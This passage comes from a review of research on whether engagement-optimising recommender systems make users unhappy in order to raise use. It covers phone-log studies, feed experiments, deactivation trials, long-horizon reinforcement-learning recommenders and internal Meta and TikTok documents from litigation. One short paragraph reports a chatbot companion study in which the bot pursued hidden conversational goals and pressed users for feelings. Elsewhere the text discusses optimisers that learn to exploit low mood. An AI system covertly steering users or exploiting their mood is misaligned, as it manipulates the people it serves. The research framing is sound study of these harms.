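- The researchers counted minutes and didn't measure whether people struggled to stop.
- They measured symptoms of depression at the start but didn't test whether people with more symptoms responded differently to a bad week.
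- They relied on the categories in Google's app store, so Snapchat counted as a communication app. Video apps also counted as non-social, though many of them use recommender systems.

Several members of the team worked for Google, which makes Android and could benefit from a reassuring result. That is a reason for others to check the analysis, and approved researchers can request the data. Some smaller studies of logged use have also found weak links or none.

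*Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* (Bradley and Howard, 2023) draws on weekly iPhone reports of phone use. For up to 12 weeks in autumn 2020, 187 students at a Canadian university uploaded screenshots of these reports. More stress didn't go with heavier phone use, overall or for any type of app, and heavier use during a week didn't predict mood at the end of it. Students who generally used their phones more reported slightly worse moods, but this is again a comparison between people. Many students left early (35 took part only once), and stress is not the same as sadness or loneliness.

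Some research has linked phone use to better mood. In *Real-world adolescent smartphone use is associated with improvements in mood* (Minich and Moreno, 2024), 191 Americans aged 12 to 17 answered up to 30 text messages over six days. Each message asked them to rate their mood from 1 to 7 and say whether they were already using their phone when it arrived. If they were, they also rated how they had felt before picking it up. The teenagers rated their mood higher when they were using their phones, and reported that it had risen by about half a point since they started. The reported improvements were slightly larger for longer sessions.

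Minich and Moreno suggest that teenagers use phones to change how they feel, and connect this with addiction. The improvement in mood fits the compensation account, but people also feel better after talking to a friend, which isn't a sign of addiction. The "before" rating also depended on memory, and a teenager interrupted in the middle of a funny video might remember the previous half hour as duller than it was. To test whether low mood leads to phone use, the researchers would have needed to ask about mood first and then record who picked up a phone.

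### Likes and depression on Twitter

Mood could affect engagement in ways other than time spent. For example, depressed people might respond differently to a platform's rewards, such as likes. In laboratory tasks, depression usually goes with a weaker response to reward, as the withdrawal account predicts. Mirea, Chen and colleagues found the opposite on Twitter, now X, in *The Reinforcement Effect of Social Media Likes in Depression*, published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in July 2026.

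Researchers analysed more than 17 million posts by 7,736 users, in three datasets. For each user, they recorded the number of posts each day and the average number of likes per post. They then estimated how strongly one day's likes predicted the number of posts the next day. They called this the user's reinforcement tendency and tested whether it was higher in people with depression.

The table shows the main results in standard deviations. All come from models that compare each user's days with that user's average and control for how much the user posted the day before.

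| Dataset | Measure of depression | Effect of likes on next-day posting | Difference associated with depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,045 users who tweeted about a diagnosis and 5,001 random users | The tweet itself | 0.030 | 0.013 |
| 601 users who answered an advertisement | One question about the past four weeks | 0.006 (not significant) | 0.026 |
| 1,089 users from a crowdsourcing site | A standard 20-item scale | −0.017 | 0.008 |

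In all three datasets, the relationship between likes and later posting was more positive among people with depression. The researchers registered their plan for the third dataset in advance, which makes it less likely that they found the result by trying many analyses.

The differences are very small. In the first dataset, a day with one standard deviation more likes than usual preceded a rise in posting of 0.030 standard deviations among the random users and 0.043 among those who reported a diagnosis. In the third, days with more likes than usual generally preceded less posting. The figures in the table imply that likes would increase posting only among people whose depression scores were more than two standard deviations above average. For most people with raised scores in that dataset, "greater reinforcement" meant a smaller drop in posting. Mirea and colleagues think this may be because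 likes had less effect on users who received few of them.

Several other analyses didn't support the finding. When the researchers used all five answers to the depression question in the second dataset, instead of dividing people into high and low groups, the difference fell to 0.004 and was no longer significant. In the third dataset, a doctor's diagnosis made no significant difference. The results for retweets were significant only in that dataset.

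Loneliness didn't significantly change the effect of likes, which Mirea and colleagues take as a sign that the effect is specific to depression. But they tested loneliness only in the second dataset, where even the result for depression was borderline. In the third dataset, they grouped symptoms into three broader dimensions. The difference was 0.013 for anxiety and depression, and 0.010 for each of the other two, social withdrawal and compulsivity. Only the first was significant, but the three estimates are too close to give much reason to think the effect is specific to depression.

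Something else could also increase both likes and posting. If a user's football team reaches a final, her posts about it may get more likes than usual that day, and she may post more the next day because people are still talking about the match. Mirea and colleagues' controls wouldn't remove this effect, but it would explain the difference between the groups only if depressed users were more prone to it. Posting is also a small part of what people do on social media, and the study didn't measure scrolling.

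In the accompanying editorial, *Do Likes Reinforce Depression?*, Huys and Orben argue that sensitivity to reward may depend on the setting. People with depression might lose interest in most things but respond strongly to likes. They note that we would expect the same pattern if likes were addictive, though the study didn't measure addiction.

The editorial also says that the time lag in the data suggests that depression came first and made people more sensitive to likes, but that lag is between likes and posts. Mirea and colleagues measured depression only once and didn't know when the symptoms began, so their data can't show whether depression came before the sensitivity.

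A 2026 preprint by Davidson and colleagues is better suited to that question because it followed people over time. According to Huys and Orben, greater sensitivity to likes predicted later declines in mental health, but not vice versa. Orben is also an author of the preprint.

If that result holds up, it changes what Mirea and colleagues' finding means for engagement optimisation. People who respond strongly to likes would be at greater risk of depression, but making someone depressed wouldn't make them respond more strongly. A platform would therefore have a reason to give these users more likes, for instance by showing their posts to friendlier audiences, but no reason to make them unhappy. It might still harm them as a by-product.

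### Dependence on chatbots

Chatbots raise the same question about cause and effect. A teenager might depend on a chatbot because he is lonely, or become lonelier because he talks to it instead of to classmates. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to survey the same adolescents several times about loneliness and signs of dependence, and ideally collect their chat logs.

Researchers can follow chatbot users closely for several weeks, at least with adults. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a companion called Day and had 22 adults talk to it for a month, in about 192 sessions totalling roughly 75 hours. They gave Day goals for its conversations and revealed them to participants only afterwards. Some participants felt pushed when Day kept asking for more detail about their feelings. The study examined who steers such a conversation,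 not whether people come to depend on the chatbot, and its sample was too small to show how loneliness and chatbot use affect each other.

### Why questionnaires and logs disagree

Links between low mood and later use are clearest in questionnaires and weakest in phone logs, partly because people are bad at estimating their own use. Winbush and colleagues cite a study of 187 young people in Hong Kong whose estimates exceeded their logged use by about 760 minutes a week, or nearly two hours a day. Bradley and Howard cite a meta-analysis in which fewer than 10% of estimates came within 5% of the logged time.

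Random errors in people's estimates of their use would make a real relationship with wellbeing look weaker. But Minich and Moreno point to evidence that people with lower wellbeing overestimate their use, which makes the relationship look stronger. Suppose two people each spend an hour a day on TikTok. The happy one reports an hour, and the unhappy one, who feels she is wasting her life, reports an hour and a half. A survey would then show the unhappy person using the app 50% more.

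This kind of bias could also make loneliness appear to increase later use when it doesn't. If the unhappy person always overestimated by half an hour, controlling for her earlier answer would remove most of the problem. But suppose loneliness in September gradually makes a student more critical of himself, so that by March he describes the same habits as out of control. In a cross-lagged model, his higher score would appear as an effect of loneliness on use. For these reasons, the questionnaire figure of 0.10 is more likely to be too high than too low as an estimate of how loneliness affects behaviour.

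Phone logs can miss use on a laptop or a second phone, and don't record what the person saw or whether they wanted to stop. A woman who used to enjoy an hour of videos every night may now spend that hour wishing she could go to sleep. Her score for problematic use would rise while her log stayed the same, and both would be accurate.

Platforms optimise logged behaviour, and the best logs available to researchers show almost no average increase in use after a bad week. If loneliness makes use harder to control but not longer or more frequent, lonely users suffer more, but a system rewarded for minutes and visits gets no extra reward for making people lonely. It could still be rewarded for making particular groups, such as depressed teenagers, feel worse if their use rises enough when they do. Testing this would require months of logs from those groups, alongside regular measures of mood and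 control over use.

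## Field experiments on social media

Phone logs can show what people did after a bad week, but because the bad week wasn't randomly assigned, it's hard to tell whether it caused what they did. Field experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning changes to people on real platforms, such as which posts they see or whether they use the platform at all. They can therefore test some of the four conditions under which an optimiser gains by making users unhappy: the optimiser can change how users feel, feeling worse makes them use the platform more, the optimiser can detect this gain, and nothing outweighs the gain.

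### Twitter's feed compared with two others

The easiest of these conditions to study is whether ranking can change how users feel. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based feed with a chronological one. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. On average, between two and three tweets appeared in both sets.

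Participants then rated each tweet without being told which feed it came from. They reported how angry, sad, anxious and happy it made them, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Everyone rated tweets from both feeds, so only the order of the tweets was random.

The engagement-based tweets made readers angrier (by 0.27 standard deviations), more anxious (0.12) and sadder (0.09), but also happier (0.12). The standard deviation here measures how much users' average ratings differed from one another. The effect on anger would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 61st, and the effect on sadness would move them to the 54th. Among political tweets, the effect on anger was 0.37.

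Milli and colleagues predicted that tweets selected by the engagement-based algorithm would make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because they assumed that pleasant feelings bring users back. This was the only one of their five main predictions that failed, although the tweets did make people happier. The algorithm seems to have favoured tweets that provoked strong feelings of any kind, and anger by far the most.

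Overall, people wanted the engagement-based tweets slightly more than the chronological ones (0.06), but among political tweets, they wanted the engagement-based ones less (−0.18). Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the engagement-based feed made people spend more time on the platform. A company that judged its feeds by time spent would therefore have kept the engagement-based feed, even though users wanted its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed.

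The researchers also simulated a third feed, made up of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the roughly twenty they had rated. These tweets produced more happiness and less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement-based ones. We would expect some of this difference, because people who had just said that a tweet upset them were probably less likely to ask for more like it. The third feed was also less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. A platform choosing from millions of tweets might find civil ones from opponents that people would welcome.

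Milli and colleagues provide good evidence that ranking changes what people feel while they read a tweet. They didn't measure mood afterwards, and participants had to consider every tweet, including many they would normally scroll past. The study also doesn't show whether the anger increased use. Twitter's feed might have held people's attention because it made them happier, or because it was better at finding tweets on subjects they cared about.

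### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

In the best-known attempt to change users' moods through a feed, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 users for a week in January 2012 (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*). Like the Twitter comparison, the experiment bears on whether a feed can change the user's state, but it also measured one kind of engagement.

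Software classed a post as positive if it contained at least one positive word, and as negative if it contained at least one negative word. For one group of users, Facebook hid some of their friends' positive posts. Each time a user opened the feed, each positive post had a chance of being hidden, fixed for that user at between 10% and 90%. For a second group, Facebook hid negative posts in the same way. Each group had a control group, for which Facebook hid a similar share of posts regardless of emotion. The hidden posts remained visible on friends' own pages.

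The researchers then counted emotional words in the users' own posts:

| Posts hidden | Positive words, as a share of all words written | Negative words, as a share of all words written | Number of words written, compared with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Down 0.1 percentage points | Up 0.04 points | 96.7% |
| Negative | Up 0.06 points | Down 0.07 points | 99.7% |

A change of 0.1 percentage points is one positive word in every thousand. The largest effects had a Cohen's d of 0.02. If we picked one person at random from the group shown fewer positive posts and one from its control group, the person from the control group would have used the larger share of positive words about 50.6% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

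Word counts are also a poor measure of mood. A user who sees fewer wedding announcements may write less about weddings without feeling any sadder. Kramer and colleagues argue that imitation can't fully explain the results, because hiding posts that expressed one emotion also led users to express more of the opposite one. But those increases were even smaller, and the researchers didn't ask users how they felt.

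The effect on the amount people wrote matters more for engagement optimisation. Hiding positive posts, which made people's writing slightly gloomier, reduced the amount they wrote by 3.3%, while hiding negative posts reduced it by only 0.3%. An optimiser rewarded for words written would therefore have learned to keep the positive posts, and would not have gained from making people's writing gloomier. However, both groups wrote less than their controls, so people may have found a less emotional feed dull. People who write less may also scroll more, and the paper doesn't report time spent. It is puzzling that the smaller reduction has the stronger test result.

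The experiment became notorious because Facebook hadn't asked the participants for permission. Kramer and colleagues treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma, defended the decision to publish but expressed concern that the data collection might not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

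### Changing the ranking for six months

A week is too short for most changes in wellbeing. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much longer test of whether ranking changes how users feel, and of what a platform would lose by ranking differently. Between September 2024 and February 2025, a browser extension altered the feeds of people using Facebook, Reddit and X on a computer. The analysis covers 9,386 Americans, whom the researchers randomly assigned to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives:

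- One moved compassionate, curious or well-reasoned posts up the feed.
- One did the same and moved insults and outrage down.
- One replaced political posts with posts that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- One replaced political posts with others that a language model expected supporters of both parties to value.
- One added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

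Taken together, the alternatives had no detectable effect on wellbeing. They made people slightly less hostile towards the other party (0.027 standard deviations), which was the main aim. They also led people to report slightly worse recent experiences on social media (0.038). The added news and the posts challenging stereotypes caused most of that decline. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting, that people may dislike having their preconceptions challenged, and that the changes may have removed posts people valued.

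None of the five was designed to lift or lower mood, so the result doesn't show that ranking can't do so. But it does make any moderate change to a political feed less likely to affect wellbeing. The extension also didn't work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and fewer than 4,000 people answered the last survey.

Across all five alternatives, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. If X had already found the ranking that kept people on its website longest, any change should have lowered the time they spent there. Either X was aiming at something else, such as use of its phone app, or its optimisation had missed an easy gain. The models of exploitation usually assume that an optimiser finds whatever works, and this result is some evidence that a real one may not.

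Other recent ranking experiments have focused on political attitudes. Stray and colleagues mention one from 2025 in which showing people less polarising content on X for ten days made them feel warmer towards opponents. Another, from 2026, switched X users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds and found mixed effects on engagement.

### Paying people to leave

Researchers can also pay people to give up a platform and see whether they feel better. Such trials test whether the product as a whole affects users' wellbeing, but they don't show which part is responsible, because the ranking, the notifications, the contact with friends on the platform and the time taken from other activities all disappear at once.

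In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow paid Americans to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Deactivation improved an index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations. People who were unhappier at the start benefited more, and those who had deactivated used Facebook less after the payments stopped.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, tested the same idea on a far larger scale before the 2020 presidential election. Everyone deactivated their account for at least a week. A randomly chosen 27% received $150 to stay off for six weeks, and the rest received $25 to stay off for only the first week. Because both groups had agreed to deactivate, people in the control group had less reason to guess that the researchers expected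 them to feel worse. Participants reported in surveys before and after how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

The table shows the effects of the extra five weeks. The first four rows are in standard deviations, with positive numbers for improvements.

| Outcome | Facebook (19,857 people) | Instagram (15,585 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall emotional state | 0.060 | 0.041 |
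| Happiness | 0.064 | 0.044 |
| Depression | 0.039 | 0.026 (not significant) |
| Anxiety | 0.028 (not significant) | 0.024 (not significant) |
| Time on the platform's app | 37 minutes a day less | 20 minutes a day less |
| Time on all phone apps | 9 minutes a day less | No significant change |

The Facebook effect would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of emotional state to just past the 52nd. This is just over a fifth of the average effect of psychological treatments such as mindfulness and cognitive behavioural therapy, according to a review the researchers cite. The Instagram result is less certain because it no longer met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance once they adjusted for the many other outcomes in the study.

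Participants mostly replaced one app with another. Those who left Instagram spent about as long on their phones as before, but used apps such as TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat more. The 0.041 estimate therefore compares using Instagram with using its competitors. If those apps are about as bad for people, giving up all of them could help more. Those who left Facebook spent only nine minutes a day less on their phones, so any benefit from time off the phone came from that small reduction.

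Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111, and the effect on every other group was less than half as large. This fits public concern about Instagram and young women, but the researchers hadn't planned the comparison, and the differences between the groups were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.062). For Facebook, people aged 35 and over benefited more than younger people. The study excluded anyone under 18, so it doesn't show how leaving either platform affects minors.

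Unlike in the 2020 trial, people who started in a worse emotional state didn't benefit significantly more than the others. If an optimiser had been selectively keeping unhappy people unhappy, we might expect them to gain most from leaving. But the comparison split people at the median, and half of all users is far too large a group to reveal harm concentrated among 2% of users.

The study may also have missed the most attached users, because the researchers accepted only people willing to leave for $25 a week. People who couldn't bear to be without Instagram would probably have asked for more. Fewer than 1% of people who saw an invitation completed the study. Several members of the team worked for Meta, which owns both platforms, although the outside academics controlled the analysis and the company couldn't block publication. Meta also ran its own deactivation study, which became public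 through litigation.

These trials don't test whether low mood increases use. Even if people who felt better after six weeks away used the app less when they returned, losing the habit of opening it could alone explain the drop.

### Habit and weak self-control

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) separated habit from self-control in an experiment on about 2,000 American adults with Android phones. The experiment bears on whether a platform that harms its users loses more than it gains, for example because they cut back or leave. That loss would be smaller if people kept using the platform against their own wishes.

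The researchers define addiction as a combination of habit formation, where using an app today increases the demand for it tomorrow, and a self-control problem, where people use it more today than they would have chosen in advance. They studied Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, and recorded use with an app they had built.

To measure habit, researchers offered a random group of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the other participants for three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the next three. The most likely reason is that three weeks of lighter use had weakened the habit.

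To measure self-control, the researchers gave another random group a tool for setting daily time limits, which in most cases people couldn't override until the next day. Setting limits was optional, but 78% set one that restricted their use and were still using limits at the end. Use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 for three weeks' access to the tool, which would not benefit someone with perfect self-control.

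The two results can be combined to estimate how much use comes from weak self-control. Each minute of unwanted use also strengthens the habit and so leads to further use later. A simple version of the calculation goes as follows:

1. The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day in one three-week period. The after-effects were 19 minutes in the next period and 12 in the one after, so they shrank to about 63% of their size each time.
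2. If they kept shrinking at that rate, all the later reductions would add up to 19/(1 − 0.63), or about 52 minutes.
3. The total reduction is therefore 56 + 52 = 108 minutes, about 1.9 times the original cut.
4. If better self-control removed 22 minutes a day in every period, use would eventually settle about 22 × 1.9 = 42 minutes lower.

Allcott and colleagues fit a fuller model to several results at once and estimate that weak self-control accounts for 48 minutes of use a day, or 31% of the time participants spent on these apps. The estimate depends on assumptions, including that habits fade steadily. The model also treats the time limits as a full cure for weak self-control, which probably makes the estimate too low. However, the surveys encouraged people to set limits that matched their ideal use, and simply offering the tool might have had less effect. The participants had also volunteered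 for a study of phone use, and it took place early in the pandemic, when people used their phones more than usual.

If the estimate is roughly right, a platform that optimises for time spent gets almost a third of that time from use that people would have ruled out beforehand. The platform would then have reason to make its product harder to put down, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, where moreish content makes sessions longer. Habit and weak self-control can increase use whether people are happy or sad, and it may be easier for an optimiser to increase use through them than by making people miserable.

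The survey results fit this reading. Both groups scored lower on a measure of smartphone addiction and reported losing less sleep to their phones and using them less mindlessly. The people paid to cut back also had better overall wellbeing, mainly because they could concentrate better. Their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression didn't change significantly, even though they had cut their use by almost an hour a day.

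Participants accurately predicted the lasting effect of the payments and underestimated their own future use by only about 4%. But those who knew payments were coming barely cut down in advance, although this would have weakened the habit and made the later reduction easier. People may understand that an app is habit-forming but not consider this when they open it.

### How far ahead deployed systems look

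An optimiser's time horizon partly determines whether it can detect any increase in engagement caused by users' low mood. Most ranking, including X's formula, relies on short-term predictions, but engineers at several companies have described reinforcement learning systems that count later rewards.

Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019) tested a system at YouTube that learned which videos to propose from a catalogue of millions, described in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*. It was one of several systems that supplied candidates to a separate ranking model. Its reward included what the user did over the next four to ten hours, so it could favour a video that led to more viewing the same evening, but it generally did not count a visit the next day. A system with this horizon would therefore reject the mood-lowering content in the two-mood example.

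Facebook has used reinforcement learning to decide whether to send a notification. Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018) report in *Horizon* that the system received a reward when people interacted with Facebook and a penalty for each notification it sent. It treated the notifications available for a person as a sequence, so it could learn that sending one now affected the response to later ones. It replaced models that predicted only the response to a single notification.

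In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a system to shorten the total time between a user's visits over many sessions. The Chinese video app Kuaishou adopted the system, which adjusts the weights in its ranking formula. The reward covers the days over which a change in mood could matter. If some mixture of videos lowered people's mood and this made them come back sooner, the system would be rewarded for it. The researchers didn't measure mood, so nobody outside the company can tell whether that has happened or whether people came back because the videos were better.

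These papers show that at least a few large products have used long-horizon learning. They can't show how common it is, because companies publish only some of what they build and may have since replaced these systems.

A company can detect smaller gains with larger A/B tests. Facebook's 2012 experiment had about 155,000 people in each group. In Winbush and colleagues' phone logs, time on social apps had a standard deviation of about 67 minutes a day. With that much variation, a test of Facebook's size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 minutes a day. It would easily detect the five minutes a day that the harmful policy can gain in the two-mood example, but it would not show what caused the gain.

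If only 2% of users responded in that way and the rest were unaffected, the average gain would be 0.1 minutes, and a test would need about seven million people in each group to detect it. The largest platforms have enough users for that, but smaller ones don't. An algorithm that personalises the feed might still find the 2%, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did.

### Why harm from use doesn't prove exploitation

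Suppose that leaving Facebook makes people happier by 0.06 standard deviations because they argue less about politics. A deactivation trial would produce the same figure under any of three explanations for the arguments. Facebook's ranking may have promoted them because they attracted comments, which would make the harm a by-product of optimising engagement. The ranking may instead have learned that people who feel bad come back more often. Or the arguments may have come from users' own choice of friends, and a chronological feed would have contained just as many.

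A trial could test whether ranked feeds make users unhappier, and whether a feed might do so because low mood increases use. It would randomly give users one of three feeds for several months and measure their mood and use throughout. The first feed would be chronological, the second would rank posts by the user's predicted next response, and the third would learn to maximise use over the following month. If people were no happier with the chronological feed, ranking would probably not be the cause of their unhappiness. If the third feed increased use by lowering mood, its users would become unhappier than those with the second, and their use would rise most on the days after their mood had fallen.

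Even that pattern could have another cause, such as long sessions that both lower mood and build a habit. A fourth feed using Farquhar and colleagues' method, which does not reward the system for engagement gained by changing users' moods, could help to rule this out. If the month-long optimiser had been exploiting low mood, users of the fourth feed should be happier and spend less time on it. If the harm was only a by-product of ordinary engagement, it would persist.

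The length of such a trial would matter as much as its design. If an app made people lonelier by 0.01 standard deviations a month, the effect after five weeks would be about 0.012, which even the 2025 deactivation study could not reliably detect. After two years it would be 0.24, four times the effect of leaving Facebook in that study. People's use of an app can also take months to settle after a change. Stray and colleagues cite research suggesting that people take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, and Facebook has found that a short test of sending fewer notifications can give the opposite result to a long one.

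Experiments that randomly assign individuals miss effects that arise when a whole community changes. A student who quits Instagram by herself may miss invitations that her friends still post there, so she may feel lonelier than if they had all quit together. Similarly, when researchers change the ranking for a few thousand people, creators have no reason to post anything different. If a platform changed the ranking for everyone, creators would adapt, and both the benefits and the harms could be larger.

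Outside researchers can reorder a feed with a browser extension, but they can't easily retrain a platform's algorithm on a month of its users' behaviour or change what its phone app shows. A platform could run the four-feed trial with its existing A/B testing system and a short mood survey.

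## Company documents and court cases

Outside researchers can't see what a platform's staff know about its effects on people. Lawsuits have revealed some of this, because American courts can order companies to hand over internal research and make employees testify under oath. This evidence is mainly useful for judging intent, that is, whether optimisation produced a harm that nobody at the company noticed, staff noticed a harm and left it in place, or the company built a feature to be hard to stop using.

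Many internal documents became public through a brief that school districts filed in November 2025 against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, which one of the districts' law firms has published (Lieff Cabraser, 2025). The districts say they had to spend money dealing with the effects of students' compulsive use. They wrote the brief to stop the companies from ending the cases before trial, so they had a strong reason to pick the most damaging quotations. In the *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*, the judge refused to end one of these cases, brought by Breathitt County in Kentucky, but this means only that a jury could reasonably side with the district.

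### Meta's surveys of problematic use

Meta's researchers repeatedly asked people whether they struggled to control their use. The table gives the main surveys in Lieff Cabraser's brief:

| Year | Method and sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Survey of 1,300 Facebook users, used to build a model | The model classed nearly 200,000 people as addicted |
| 2018 | Survey of 20,000 American Facebook users, matched with their activity over the previous month | 3.1% had severe problematic use and 55% mild |
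| 2019 | Survey of 42,000 people in several countries, with revised questions | 12.5% had problematic use |
| 2023 | Study following 4,000 American teenagers over a school year (early results) | 28% had difficulty controlling their use, and 37% paid little attention to how they used Instagram |
| 2023 | Survey of 30,000 adults and 30,000 teenagers in 12 countries | 20% of teenagers felt little control over their Instagram use |

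The 12.5% in the 2019 survey said that, "very often" or "all the time", they both felt guilty about their Facebook use or unable to control it, and found that it harmed their sleep, parenting, relationships or productivity. This is close to the usual meaning of compulsive use, though it is not a clinical diagnosis.

The researchers had changed the questions and added other countries, so the rise from 3.1% to 12.5% doesn't mean that the problem quadrupled in a year. Meta published the 3.1% figure as an upper bound. The school districts say this is false, since the same study found mild problems in another 55% of users. Whether mild cases should count is debatable, but readers of the published estimate needed to know about them to form a view. The districts also say that Meta never disclosed the 2019 result.

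These surveys can't show that Facebook or Instagram caused the difficulty, but the 2018 study matched people's answers with their activity, which shows that Meta could look for signs of compulsive use in its own data. Meta's researchers associated problematic use with frequent checking, a lot of time on the app and passive use late at night. A company that knows this could estimate which users are struggling and change what it shows them.

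In 2019, Meta also surveyed 2,503 Instagram users aged 13 to 17, and one in five said that Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. Of those who had felt lonely, 21% said the feeling started on Instagram, as did 10% of those who had felt sad or depressed. The districts don't mention how many teenagers said that Instagram made them feel better. People are also often wrong about what caused a mood, so these answers are weaker evidence than an experiment.

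### Project Mercury

Meta began an experiment called Project Mercury, which its researchers designed with the survey firm Nielsen in late 2019. They planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and compare them with people who used the platforms as normal. They would combine surveys with platform logs and data from participants' phones. According to Lieff Cabraser, staff considered the design much better than those of earlier outside studies.

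In pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves with others less. Meta then halted the project. The districts' account doesn't include the number of participants or the size of the effects, so we can't tell whether the improvement was larger than the small one Allcott and colleagues found in their Facebook trial.

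Meta said at the time that negative media coverage had biased the answers. Inside the company, Nick Clegg, then a senior executive, asked whether media coverage could really account for the whole effect, and another employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. A third worried that if the results leaked, Meta would look like a tobacco company that had hidden its research. Legal Reader reported that, after the brief became public, Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the pilot flawed and attributed its results to participants' expectations.

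Expectations are a problem for any study of this kind. Someone who has read that Facebook makes people miserable may report feeling better after a week away, even if nothing else has changed. But instead of stopping the project, Meta could have reduced the problem by having both groups leave Facebook, one for longer than the other, as Allcott and colleagues did. Some Meta employees worked on that academic trial in 2020, so the company hadn't abandoned the question altogether.

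In December 2020, senators asked Facebook whether it could determine if heavier use among teenage girls was correlated with depression. Facebook answered "No", which the districts call a lie. The answer may have been literally true, because the Mercury pilot tested the effect of quitting, not that correlation, but it omitted what the pilot had found.

Like the academic trials, even a completed Mercury wouldn't have tested whether low mood increases use.

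### TikTok and the complaint of selective quotation

Less public evidence exists about TikTok's research. In one document that Lieff Cabraser quotes, TikTok staff described the app as addictive, called compulsive use "rampant" and wrote that it "correlates with a slew of negative mental effects". The districts quote these phrases without a method or a sample, so it is unclear whether TikTok measured the correlation itself or took it from other research. The document is better evidence that TikTok knew of a possible problem than of how large the problem was.

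Meta and TikTok have both complained that their opponents quote selectively, and one of the best-known quotations supports that complaint. In a Meta chat, the researcher Shayli Jimenez wrote that "IG is a drug", and a colleague replied, "We're basically pushers." Jimenez later testified that the comments were sarcastic, according to Briefly's *Meta allegedly buried internal research on social media harms*, which summarises Politico's reporting.

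A survey of 42,000 people can't be dismissed as a joke, but the internal studies that become public may not be representative. After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence* introduces a catalogue of 31 internal Meta studies made public through leaks or litigation. Whistleblowers leak what alarms them, and lawyers cite what helps their clients, so reassuring results are less likely to be included. Meta could address this bias most convincingly by publishing all of its research on wellbeing.

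### Unnoticed, tolerated and designed harm

Suppose an A/B test shows that notifications sent late at night bring more teenagers back, and the company adopts them. If nobody checks how these teenagers sleep, the harm goes unnoticed. If a researcher shows that they are losing sleep and the company keeps the notifications anyway, it is tolerating the harm. If engineers look for teenagers who are trying to put their phones down and send them extra notifications, they are designing the product to be hard to stop using. The notification might look the same to the teenager in all three cases.

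In recorded testimony played at a trial in New Mexico, Instagram head Adam Mosseri acknowledged that Meta's platforms may make unwanted recommendations, such as content about babies for a woman who had had a miscarriage (Fortune, 2026). A system that predicts clicks could do this without anyone intending to hurt her. Mosseri pointed to a tool that lets users reset their recommendations, but it helps only people who know about it and want to use it.

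Some Meta staff anticipated that optimisation itself could cause harm. One company document in Lieff Cabraser's brief contains a warning that "sophisticated reinforcement learning" might make technology addiction worse. In December 2020, a senior data scientist wrote that trying to increase sessions, or visits, gave Meta an incentive to make its products more addictive without making them much more valuable. Both employees were making predictions and had not shown that an algorithm was behaving this way. Still, such warnings make it harder for a company to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm.

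A company can also avoid learning about harms. Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, told the US Senate that lawyers reviewed research on sensitive subjects at every stage. In his written answers, Sattizahn (2025) says he was often told that a study couldn't go ahead because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the data. The legal news service MLex (2026) reports that lawyers in the states' case against Meta alleged that the company's in-house lawyers had improperly pressured researchers to change their findings. If these accounts are right, Meta failed to notice some harms because it chose not to look for them.

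The clearest example of a tolerated harm comes from advertising. Joshua Simons, a former Facebook research scientist who is now a British member of parliament, testified about a conversation with a colleague. He said the advertising system was showing women who had just had children advertisements that made them feel bad about their bodies. The colleague had worked on ways to change this but couldn't get them adopted, because people would have clicked on fewer advertisements.

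If Simons's account is accurate, a system increased profits in a way that hurt people, staff noticed, and Facebook didn't adopt a remedy because of the lost clicks. That is close to emergent manipulation, followed by a human decision to keep it. But the account is one person's memory of a conversation, and it concerns clicks on advertisements, so it doesn't show that the women used Facebook more because they felt worse.

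The evidence that companies wanted their products to be habit-forming is stronger. Sean Parker, an early Facebook executive, said in 2017 that the people who built Facebook had wanted as much of users' time and attention as possible. He described likes and comments as small rewards that would get people to post more, and said the founders had understood this and done it anyway. The documents that Lieff Cabraser quotes include a suggestion by Mark Zuckerberg that teenagers' time on the platform should be the top goal for 2017, and a YouTube plan to make the site "a daily habit".

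None of these documents records a decision to make users sad or lonely so that they would use a product more. A company can want people to form a habit without wanting them to be unhappy. Language-learning apps, for example, try to bring people back every day.

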